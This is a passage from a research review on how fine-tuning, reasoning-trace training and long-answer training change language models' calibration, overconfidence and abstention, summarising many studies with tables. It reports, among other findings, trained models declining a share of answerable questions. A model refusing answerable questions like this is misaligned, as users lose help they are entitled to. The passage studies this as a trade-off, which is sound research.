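| Base | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Instruct, no template | 68.8% | 0.118 | 0.189 |
| Instruct, with template | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |

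For this model, the template accounts for about half of the increase in ECE, but its average effect over the six pairs was much smaller than that of post-training. When the researchers asked whether an answer was true and used the probability of "true" as confidence, the template raised ECE in three chat models and lowered it in the other three.

### The same answer in two turns

The template also marks who wrote each piece of text, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could attribute the same answer to either the model or the user. They placed each of the four options of an MMLU question in the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked for the model's confidence in it. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

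| Measure | Average of six open models | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 23.7 | 22.2 |

The extra confidence made calibration worse. In the open models, average ECE was higher by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. Moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it therefore gives a better confidence estimate without retraining.

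Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model trusts its own answer because it assumes it would not have given one it doubted. A related possible explanation is that the assistant's turn in SFT data nearly always holds an answer the developers wanted the model to learn, so a model could come to associate that position with being right. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. For the stated percentage, the question's wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may have added to the difference.

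### Why the results disagree

The table puts the designs side by side.

| Study | Models compared | Training targets | Confidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Chat models before and after SFT | One letter or label | Probability of that token | ECE fell |
| Xie and colleagues | Chat model before and after SFT | Labels, "Yes" or "No", and the model's own correct solutions | Probability of the label or of "Yes" | ECE fell |
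| Wang and colleagues | Chat model after SFT on known or unknown questions | Multiple-choice answers | Probability of the answer | ECE higher with known questions |
| Prashant and colleagues | Chat model before and after SFT | Answers about invented authors | Stated, 0 to 100 | Brier score rose |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Six models before and after SFT | Short answers, translations, mathematics | Twelve scores, judged by ranking | Mixed |
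| Proskurina and colleagues | Base and chat versions | Developers' own post-training data | Answer probability; stated percentage | ECE rose for probability, usually fell for stated confidence |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base and chat versions | Developers' own post-training data | Answer probability; three ways of asking | ECE rose |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Proskurina and colleagues show that post-training can worsen the calibration of a model's answer probabilities while improving the calibration of its stated confidence. Results for stated confidence can also reverse depending on which answers researchers ask about. Suppose a base model states 50% confidence for every answer and its chat version states 90%. If researchers ask only about the model's chosen answer, which is right 82% of the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks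 from 32 points to 8. If they ask about all four options, of which a quarter are right, the gap grows from 25 points to 65. This probably explains why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who asked about all four, found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in every chat model.

The starting model matters at least as much. Released chat models have usually had preference training or other reinforcement learning after SFT, so comparing them with their base models measures the effect of all post-training, not just SFT. The experiments in which SFT helped started with models that had already been through all these stages. Both kinds of comparison include Qwen3 4B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that its ECE on MMLU was 0.043 in the base version and 0.242 in the chat version. Xie and colleagues gave the chat version further SFT, which lowered its average ECE on other tasks from 0.163 to 0.034.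 These results are compatible if post-training as a whole makes a model overconfident and further SFT on correct answers can undo much of that overconfidence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also worsen calibration, even before preference training. In the Olmo 2 models that Tan and colleagues tested, SFT had already made calibration worse than in the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration error increased greatly after they fine-tuned Llama 2 on bare answers alone.

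The amount of training may explain why SFT sometimes does harm. Yaldiz and colleagues trained in batches of 32, so five passes over 500 questions took only about 80 updates. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, confidence diverged from accuracy after about 200 steps. The batch sizes may differ, so the step counts are only roughly comparable, but they fit the earlier finding that light training on terse answers preserves the uncertainty signal and heavy training can damage it. Longer targets do not prevent answers from becoming more probable during training. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, translation, where the targets are whole sentences, had the largest share of answers that became more probable from one pass to the next (68%), although many of those translations also improved.

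Familiar data may worsen calibration through the same mechanism. When the model already answers a training question correctly, training can lower the loss only by raising the model's confidence, so known questions reach the harmful stage sooner. Unfamiliar data can also worsen calibration, as it did when Prashant and colleagues trained on invented facts. However, the two experiments use different kinds of unfamiliar data. A model may be able to work out the answer to a science question it used to get wrong, but it cannot work out where an invented author was born.

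An overconfident model becomes more poorly calibrated when the test questions are further from its training questions. After Wang and colleagues applied standard fine-tuning to Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, the model had an accuracy of 84.8% and an ECE of 0.112 on OpenBookQA, compared with 73.5% and 0.234 on psychology questions from MMLU. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 96% on OpenBookQA and 97% on psychology, even though it was wrong more often on psychology. Distance does not determine whether SFT helps or harms, however, because the gains that Yaldiz and colleagues measured carried over to tests outside the training data. Those tests still required a single letter or label, whereas Prashant and colleagues changed the subject of the questions and also asked the model to state a number, which it had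 not been trained to do.

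## Training on reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before giving a final answer. Developers often teach this by fine-tuning a model on traces from another model. A trace can express more doubt than an answer that is just a letter or a year, because it can include false starts, second thoughts and phrases such as "I'm not sure". But users mainly rely on the final answer, and the usual way of selecting traces ensures that every trace ends in a definite answer.

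### How developers select traces

Developers usually start with problems whose answers are known. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, attempts each problem. A program checks the final answer in each trace against the known one, and the developers keep only the traces that match. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, prepared mathematical traces this way, using a 32-billion-parameter teacher from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Zhu and colleagues filtered their traces in the same way.

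Filtering out traces with wrong answers removes bad reasoning, but it also means that doubt no longer predicts errors. Suppose a teacher writes 100 traces. Forty express doubt, and 10 of those reach the right answer. Of the other 60, 50 are right. Doubt is a useful warning in the full set, since accuracy is 25% with it and 83% without it. The filter keeps only the 60 correct traces, 10 with doubt and 50 without. A model trained on them learns to express doubt in 17% of traces instead of 40%, and learns that a right answer always follows. If each trace ended with a stated confidence, the calibrated figure for the filtered data would be 100%.

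The filter also drops problems that the teacher never solves, and it keeps an unanswerable question only if the reference answer is an abstention. Without such reference answers, "I don't know" never appears as a final answer. As with terse targets, training then discourages that reply, even if several pages of reasoning come first.

### One model trained in three ways

Li and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate the filtered traces. The second learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a reward only for a correct final answer. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

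Li and colleagues measure confidence by how strongly the model favours a few next tokens. At each position, they average the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. A higher score means a more concentrated prediction. With only two tokens, for example, an even split would score 0.69 and a split of 99% to 1% would score 2.31. They call what they measured calibration, but it is discrimination, because the score is not a probability.

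The table gives averages over four mathematics tests, with 256 traces per problem for the accuracy figures.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Most confident trace | Vote among the most confident 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 46.4% |
| SFT on filtered traces | 0.526 | 59.8% | 47.2% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 56.9% | 62.8% |
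| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.2% | 53.5% |

The AUROC measures how well confidence in the first token, before any reasoning, predicts whether a majority vote will solve the problem. SFT reduced it almost to chance. After reinforcement learning it was well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, but the four models rank in the same order on the largest test, MATH500. A more serious limitation is that a trace often begins with a stock word such as "Okay", whose probability may have little to do with the problem.

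Confidence was more useful while the models were reasoning. Li and colleagues stopped a trace early if its average confidence over recent tokens fell below a threshold. For the SFT model, cutting total tokens to 30% in this way raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, and from 68.5% to 73.2% on MATH500. The distilled model made similar gains. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 21.6% to 25.1% with half its tokens, but was only 22.9% with 30%. So the SFT model's token probabilities still helped identify which traces were going wrong, even though it had been trained to imitate only successful traces.

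For all four models, picking the answer from the most confident complete trace was less accurate than taking a majority vote among complete traces. The gap was largest after SFT, at 12.6 points. Confidence was still somewhat informative for the SFT model: its most confident trace was right 47.2% of the time, compared with an average of 38.8% without early stopping, apparently for a single trace. Li and colleagues suggest that SFT makes both right and wrong traces resemble the teacher's, so their average confidence differs little. After reinforcement learning, right and wrong traces diverged in confidence once the model had settled on an approach, and a vote among the most confident tenth of traces was 5.4 points more accurate than a vote among all traces.

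These results do not isolate the effect of the filter, because Li and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on unfiltered traces. Every test problem also had an answer, so the experiment could not show what the models do when they should abstain.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention with 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern recent events or lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. For several mathematics and science tests, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, which would reduce the problem about Natalia's clips to "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether in April and May?"

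Any reply that withheld a direct answer counted as an abstention, including a request for clarification or an answer with clear caveats. A small language model judged the replies and matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

Two of the models were trained on reasoning traces: s1.1 32B, built on Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. On average, they abstained 24% less than the models they were built on. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where training on traces made their answers more accurate.

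The traces often expressed doubt that the definite final answers left out, so the judge found more uncertainty when it read both. The filter would be expected to produce this pattern. However, doubt in a trace does not reliably indicate that a question is unanswerable. Counting it as abstention produced more false alarms, especially for s1.1, which often writes "Wait" and criticises its own work.

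Longer reasoning did not reliably make models abstain from unanswerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention rate did not improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning models and other models.

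Stages other than training on traces can also reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention generally improved over the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, during SFT and DPO. But on questions with missing context, it dropped sharply during SFT, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. That would fit Kang and colleagues' findings on selective abstention.

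Tülu 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced abstention again. This fits the earlier argument that right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing. The gains from the earlier stages are harder to interpret because Tülu 3's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's 20 sources.

### The same test on newer models

The models tested in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and instruct models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes grade-school math problems with one quantity removed. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing.

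The reasoning models did better at answering answerable questions than at abstaining on unanswerable ones, while the instruct models showed the opposite pattern overall. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning fine-tuning harms abstention, but their statistical test compares the gap between the two scores, which would also widen if reasoning improved answering without affecting abstention. They also found that the reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of a trace to identify missing information, but kept writing.

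Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models abstain after noticing that a question lacks necessary information. They compared two original models with three remedies. The first was a prompt to check for missing information before answering. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded abstaining on unanswerable questions and answering the rest correctly. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, changed the format of the reasoning trace so that it begins with an explicit verdict on whether the question is answerable, and stops there if it is not.

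| Model | Version | Notices missing information | Abstains | Right on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
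| | Reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

When the original models noticed that something was missing, they still gave an answer about 60% of the time. A prompt alone increased abstention about as much as reinforcement learning did, so much of the failure was in expressing what the models already knew. With Judge-Then-Solve, the models abstained nearly every time they noticed something missing. Gu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 traces in the new format, some of which ended in abstention, then used reinforcement learning to reward endings that agreed with the verdict. However, the trained models also declined 7.6% and 5.3% of answerable questions, having declined none before. Training on traces can therefore increase abstention if some of the traces show when to abstain.

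Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the same awareness in the activations of five reasoning models. By the end of a trace, linear probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable mathematics problems with over 80% accuracy in most of the models. The researchers also interrupted traces that went on to fail and asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable. It often explained correctly, but the request reveals that the question is unanswerable, so this test probably overstates what the model had noticed unprompted.

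Liu and colleagues found confidently invented answers, but they also found that some models kept reconsidering a problem until they reached the 10,000-token limit, even after identifying it as unanswerable. An unfinished trace is a failure to abstain, but it does not mislead the user the way a made-up number does.

### Better stated confidence on answerable questions

Reasoning models appear to express their confidence more accurately than other models on answerable questions. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. They asked each model to solve the problem, assess its confidence and choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The paper prints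 identical scores for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every test, which looks like a copying error, but the pattern also holds for the other four.

Higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 32B was less accurate than the ordinary version (57% against 64%). Its stated confidence was still better calibrated (ECE of 0.209 against 0.246) and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 against 0.643).

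Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning traces of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to find out which parts matter, then had the model give its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
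| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking harmed calibration most. Without hedges, the model became overconfident and nearly always stated either 95% or 65%, but those two levels still separated right answers from wrong ones well. The doubt in a trace therefore affects the confidence the model states afterwards, even if the final answer never expresses that doubt.

Models can get this benefit without reasoning training. When Yoon and colleagues put three example traces in the prompt of the ordinary GLM-4 model, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. However, forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help. The DeepSeek-R1 model also rarely stated confidence below 55%.

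### How both results can hold

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on reasoning traces improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning tasks. But they also found that reasoning models gave significantly fewer "I don't know" replies on factual questions.

The two results are compatible because the prompts call for different kinds of reply. Yoon and colleagues required a confidence level in every reply, which let the model report its doubt separately from its answer. In AbstentionBench, the model can report doubt only by qualifying or withholding the answer, and filtered traces contain no examples of withholding one. Suppose a model must calculate a shop's sales over a month from its daily sales, but the problem doesn't name the month. After reasoning, the model is 60% sure that the intended month has 30 days.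 If the prompt requires a confidence level, the model can state 60%. Otherwise, it may multiply the daily sales by 30 and report the result without comment.

The questions also test different kinds of self-knowledge. Estimating whether a trivia answer is right is not the same as noticing that a problem lacks a premise, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other. A direct test would ask reasoning models to state their confidence on unanswerable questions, which neither Yoon and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues did. (Agreement between samples, the measure on which reasoning made base models look underconfident, is different again.)

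If this explanation is right, developers could also train a model's confidence reports separately from its reasoning. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) does this by computing the loss only on a confidence score that follows the answer.

### Phrases associated with confidence

Particular phrases in a reasoning trace might raise or lower a model's confidence in its answer. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for such phrases in traces from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each trace they added "So, the answer is" and recorded the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They then fitted a regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appears.

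In a DeepSeek-R1 model, "really stuck" and "perhaps" predicted lower confidence. "Options hmm" predicted higher confidence, although a reader might take it as a sign of hesitation. Phrases that predicted confidence often had little relation to accuracy. Some associations probably reflect the subject of the question. For example, "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem" also predicted low confidence, presumably because they occur in mathematics problems that are hard for the model.

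Ozaki and colleagues tested for a causal effect by telling the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. In Phi-4 mini, it fell from 0.285 to 0.128 with almost no change in accuracy. They also told the models to use the phrases, and report that this made the models more overconfident. But in their printed results, ECE fell in five of the seven models under that instruction too. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding any instruction about these phrases to the prompt.

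Better evidence comes from a version without the instruction, which reduced the probability of the phrases during generation. This lowered ECE in several models and generally preserved accuracy, whereas banning the phrases outright sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. But these results depend on the probability of the final letter after a trace, which Yaldiz and colleagues showed to be a poor measure of confidence.

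### When fine-tuning removes the trace

A company that adapts a reasoning model to its own field may have only questions and answers, without reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry data of this kind. Each training answer gave an explanation and then the final answer, but the explanation was outside the markers that enclose a trace.

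Two of the models, Qwen3 8B and Nemotron 7B, stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. For a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 8B, valid traces fell to 0% when the training data omitted both the trace and its markers, but 71% of replies still had a valid trace when the data included the markers with nothing between them.

The damage extended beyond chemistry to grade-school mathematics, where Qwen3 produced a valid trace for 60% of problems after its default form of fine-tuning. It got 98% of those problems right but only 80% of all problems, so it was right on about 53% of the problems without a valid trace. Those problems may have been harder, so the missing traces need not explain the whole difference.

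Leaving the empty trace out of the loss prevented much of the collapse, because training no longer rewarded the model for writing nothing between the markers. Adding traces from GPT-5 mini to the training data worked well for three of the models but failed for Olmo 3 7B, which produced valid traces on only 22% of the mathematics problems, mainly because it didn't finish them.

Twist and colleagues did not measure confidence or abstention. But when Yoon and colleagues removed the trace from a reasoning model, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence more than tripled on TriviaQA. A model that stops producing traces after fine-tuning may also become overconfident. A developer who checks only its accuracy on the new task would not notice.

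## Training on long answers

A reasoning trace can contain doubt that never reaches the final answer. The reader sees all of a long answer, and each claim in it can have its own hedge. An answer about the first Tour de France could name the winner plainly and say that the number of stages is uncertain, which isn't possible in a short answer like "1903". But every extra sentence in a long answer also adds a claim that the model may have no grounds for.

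Suppose a model puts the facts it knows best first. Its first claim has a 95% chance of being right, and each later claim is two points less likely to be right, down to 77% for the tenth. A one-claim answer is then wholly right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a ten-claim answer is wholly right is

0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91 × … × 0.77 = 0.22

The long answer is still more informative, with 8.6 true claims on average. It also contains 1.4 false ones, and without hedges the reader can't tell which they are. If errors tend to occur together, more answers will be entirely correct, but never more than 77%, because the least accurate claim is right only 77% of the time.

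### Why developers chose long answers

Two studies from early 2024 gave developers a reason to train on long answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples, in 46% of comparisons and lost in 28%. Human evaluators, told to disregard length, preferred the long-answer model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

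Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got similar results on three datasets, and also trained models on the shortest answers. Those models' losses to models trained on the full datasets exceeded their wins by about 80 percentage points. Shen read 50 of the comparisons that the long-answer model won. In 33 of them, both replies met the request about equally well and GPT-4 preferred the more detailed one.

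Neither result is evidence about calibration, because the judges compared whole replies and nobody measured the models' confidence. The longest Alpaca answers also come mostly from requests to write, generate, create or compose something, so selecting by length changed the mix of tasks as well as the format.

### Running out of reliable facts

Accuracy falls as answers get longer, at least in GPT-4o. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the model for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length. They split each reply into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

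They tested three explanations on the biographies:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** The researchers altered facts in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and over everything after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.
- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** The model wrote about a person's early life at various lengths, then 200 words about their career. The accuracy of the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.5%. It was just as stable when the first section covered personal life.
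- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, covering the same topics in equal amounts overall. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

The third explanation fits best, though the evidence for it is indirect because nobody can inspect what GPT-4o knows. The decline in accuracy also seems to happen early. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the second hundred words must be about 90% accurate to bring the average down to 92.2%, and the next three hundred about 89%. This estimate is rough because a 500-word biography isn't just a 100-word one with more added, but it suggests that the model uses the facts it is surest of first, and that its accuracy is fairly steady after that.

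Zhao, Liu and colleagues changed the prompt, not the model's weights. Training on long answers may create the same pressure even when the prompt doesn't specify a length, which would fit the false detail in the biographies that Kang and colleagues studied.

### Removing uncertain claims

Long training answers can also teach a model to make claims it has no grounds for. For example, one LIMA answer cites a 2009 paper to show that glial cells in the brain migrate, and a small model is unlikely to know that reference. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of removing such claims from the training answers.

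They first estimated how uncertain the model was about each claim. For every token in the claim, they took the model's most likely alternatives and used a second model to sort them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. Suppose the text so far is "The first Tour took place in", and the model gives 30% to "1903", 30% to other years and 40% to "France". "France" neither keeps nor contradicts the meaning of "1903", so they ignore it, and the token scores 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of its token scores, which is 0.5 here if all the other tokens score 1.

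Claims in the top quarter for uncertainty counted as uncertain. In the first variant, UNITcut, a language model rewrote each answer to leave out the uncertain claims. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on different amounts of LFRQA, with and without LIMA. LFRQA is a set of long human-written answers in seven fields. They tested the models on 500 biographies and on descriptions of 500 other entities, many of them obscure. Truthfulness is the share of claims that a fact-checking program confirmed. Informativeness is how often GPT-4o, told to ignore whether the replies were true, found a reply more informative than one from a LIMA-trained model, with ties counting as half.

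These are the results with all of LFRQA and no LIMA.

| Model | Test | Truthfulness, original answers | Truthfulness, UNITcut | Informativeness, original answers | Informativeness, UNITcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| | Other entities | 73.8% | 88.9% | 18.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Biographies | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 39.7% |
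| | Other entities | 80.6% | 83.1% | 39.9% | 45.2% |

Truthfulness rose in all 32 comparisons across the training mixtures. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but in only 5 of 16 for Qwen, so the trade-off is much clearer in Llama, the weaker model.

Cutting claims also shortens the training answers, and shorter replies tend to be more accurate anyway. A later re-test makes it less likely that length explains the whole gain. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applied UNITcut to Qwen3 4B with a different dataset. On biographies, the model made almost as many true claims as after ordinary SFT (5,043 against 5,061), but the share of its claims that were true rose from 36% to 45%, because nearly all the claims it stopped making were false.

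### Listing uncertain claims after the answer

The second variant, UNITref, keeps the original answer and adds a section on its reliability. If the answer contains one to ten uncertain claims, the section lists them. If there are none, it expresses confidence in the whole answer, and if there are more than ten, it expresses a lack of confidence in most of it. This format uses the space in a long answer to express doubt about particular claims.

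The answers themselves were about as truthful and informative as after ordinary SFT. Wu and colleagues scored the added sections by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of uncertain claims that the model listed and the share of certain claims that it left out. A model that lists claims at random scores 50%. The trained models scored between 57% and 72%, so they had partly learned to predict which claims counted as uncertain under the researchers' measure.

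They were much worse at listing claims that were actually false, scoring between 50% and 55%. A model that lists 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score 54%, and its list would give a reader little help in deciding what to check.

The uncertainty estimate itself accounts for much of this. Even when the researchers applied it directly to the finished answers with the best possible threshold, balanced accuracy reached only 57% to 66%. Training improved self-expression, but the estimate being expressed was a poor guide to errors.

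### Training only on facts the model can recall

Becker and colleagues replaced the uncertainty estimate with a direct test of recall. They used 3,467 answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The answers contained 18.5 claims on average. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps.

1. GPT-5 mini splits each answer into claims and identifies those that depend on factual knowledge.
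2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Suppose the base model gives 1903 as the year of the first Tour de France in 40% of its samples, and any other year contradicts the claim. The claim would pass this test only about 3% of the time, while a fact the model recalls in 90% of samples would pass about 95% of the time. The method therefore removes most half-known facts instead of teaching the model to hedge them.

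For Qwen3 4B, about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims failed the test, an average of 2.4 per answer. A model trained on ordinary long answers therefore does have to state things it doesn't reliably know.

The table gives results on 500 biographies after training on the same prompts. The false claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | True claims | False claims (approx.) | Share true |
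| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers, unchecked (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Training on the base model's own answers is not enough, because they also contain invented facts. Recall Rewrite reduced false claims the most, but the resulting model refused half the biographies and made about half as many true claims overall as the ordinary SFT model. The biographies it did write had about ten true claims each, as many as after ordinary SFT, and eight false ones instead of 18. Part of that improvement comes from refusing to write about obscure people. The model mostly refused subjects about which the ordinary SFT model had invented facts, but on the other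 test, which covered varied entities, it also refused some well-known ones.

The model also refused more answerable questions. On a balanced set of questions about real and invented concepts, it refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44%. The published scores imply that it also refused about 27% of the answerable ones, up from 12%.

A further experiment by Becker and colleagues separates knowledge from length better than the main comparison does. They kept the numbers of prompts, answers (1,777) and refusals (302) in the training data fixed, and varied only the share of knowledge-dependent claims that the base model knew.

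| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused | True claims in biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% |

The most truthful model had the longest training answers, so shorter answers cannot explain its advantage. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the most truthful one refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding about pairing "I don't know" targets with the right questions. If the definite answers also contain many claims the model doesn't know, its uncertainty no longer predicts a refusal.

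Training on half unknown claims gave almost the same result as training on only unknown claims. A developer who removes only some of the unknown claims may therefore gain little, although this experiment used one small model and one dataset.

### The same facts in short and long answers

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models express doubt in long and short answers. The benchmark has about 4,000 long questions, each asking for several named facts, such as a film's director, release date and running time. Each fact also has a short question. A fact counts as unknown to a model if all five sampled answers to the short question are wrong.

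The models were prompted to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, but none of the ten did so for more than 6% of unknown facts in either format. Eight expressed uncertainty about a slightly larger share of unknown facts in short answers than in long ones. For nine of the ten, definite statements were less accurate in long answers than in short ones.

Yang and colleagues then trained two models to express uncertainty, using SFT followed by DPO on short answers, long answers or a mixture. The training sets were the same size and came from other sources. In the table, "doubt" is the share of unknown facts about which the model expressed uncertainty, and "right" is the share of known facts it stated correctly.

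| Model | Training | Long: doubt | Long: right | Short: doubt | Short: right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| | Short | 13.4% | 73.7% | 38.6% | 79.5% |
| | Mixed | 34.2% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 79.4% |
| | Long | 40.7% | 57.6% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.2% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 89.7% |
| | Short | 10.8% | 79.5% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| | Mixed | 43.1% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 81.9% |
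| | Long | 37.8% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 62.7% |

Long answers can therefore teach a model to express doubt if the training data contains it, and the model then expresses doubt on short questions too. Training on short answers had much less effect on long ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that long-form training benefits both formats, but on short questions it cut the share of known facts stated correctly from almost 90% to just over 60%. On a measure that counts both correct statements of known facts and doubt about unknown ones, Mistral did better on short questions after short training (64.1%) than after long training (60.8%). Llama did better after long training, by a smaller margin (65.0% against 63.7%).

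Some of the apparent loss may be reasonable caution. One right answer in five was enough for a fact to count as known, so a model loses credit for hedging on a fact that barely met this threshold, even though a reader would want the hedge.

### Whether length is a sign of doubt

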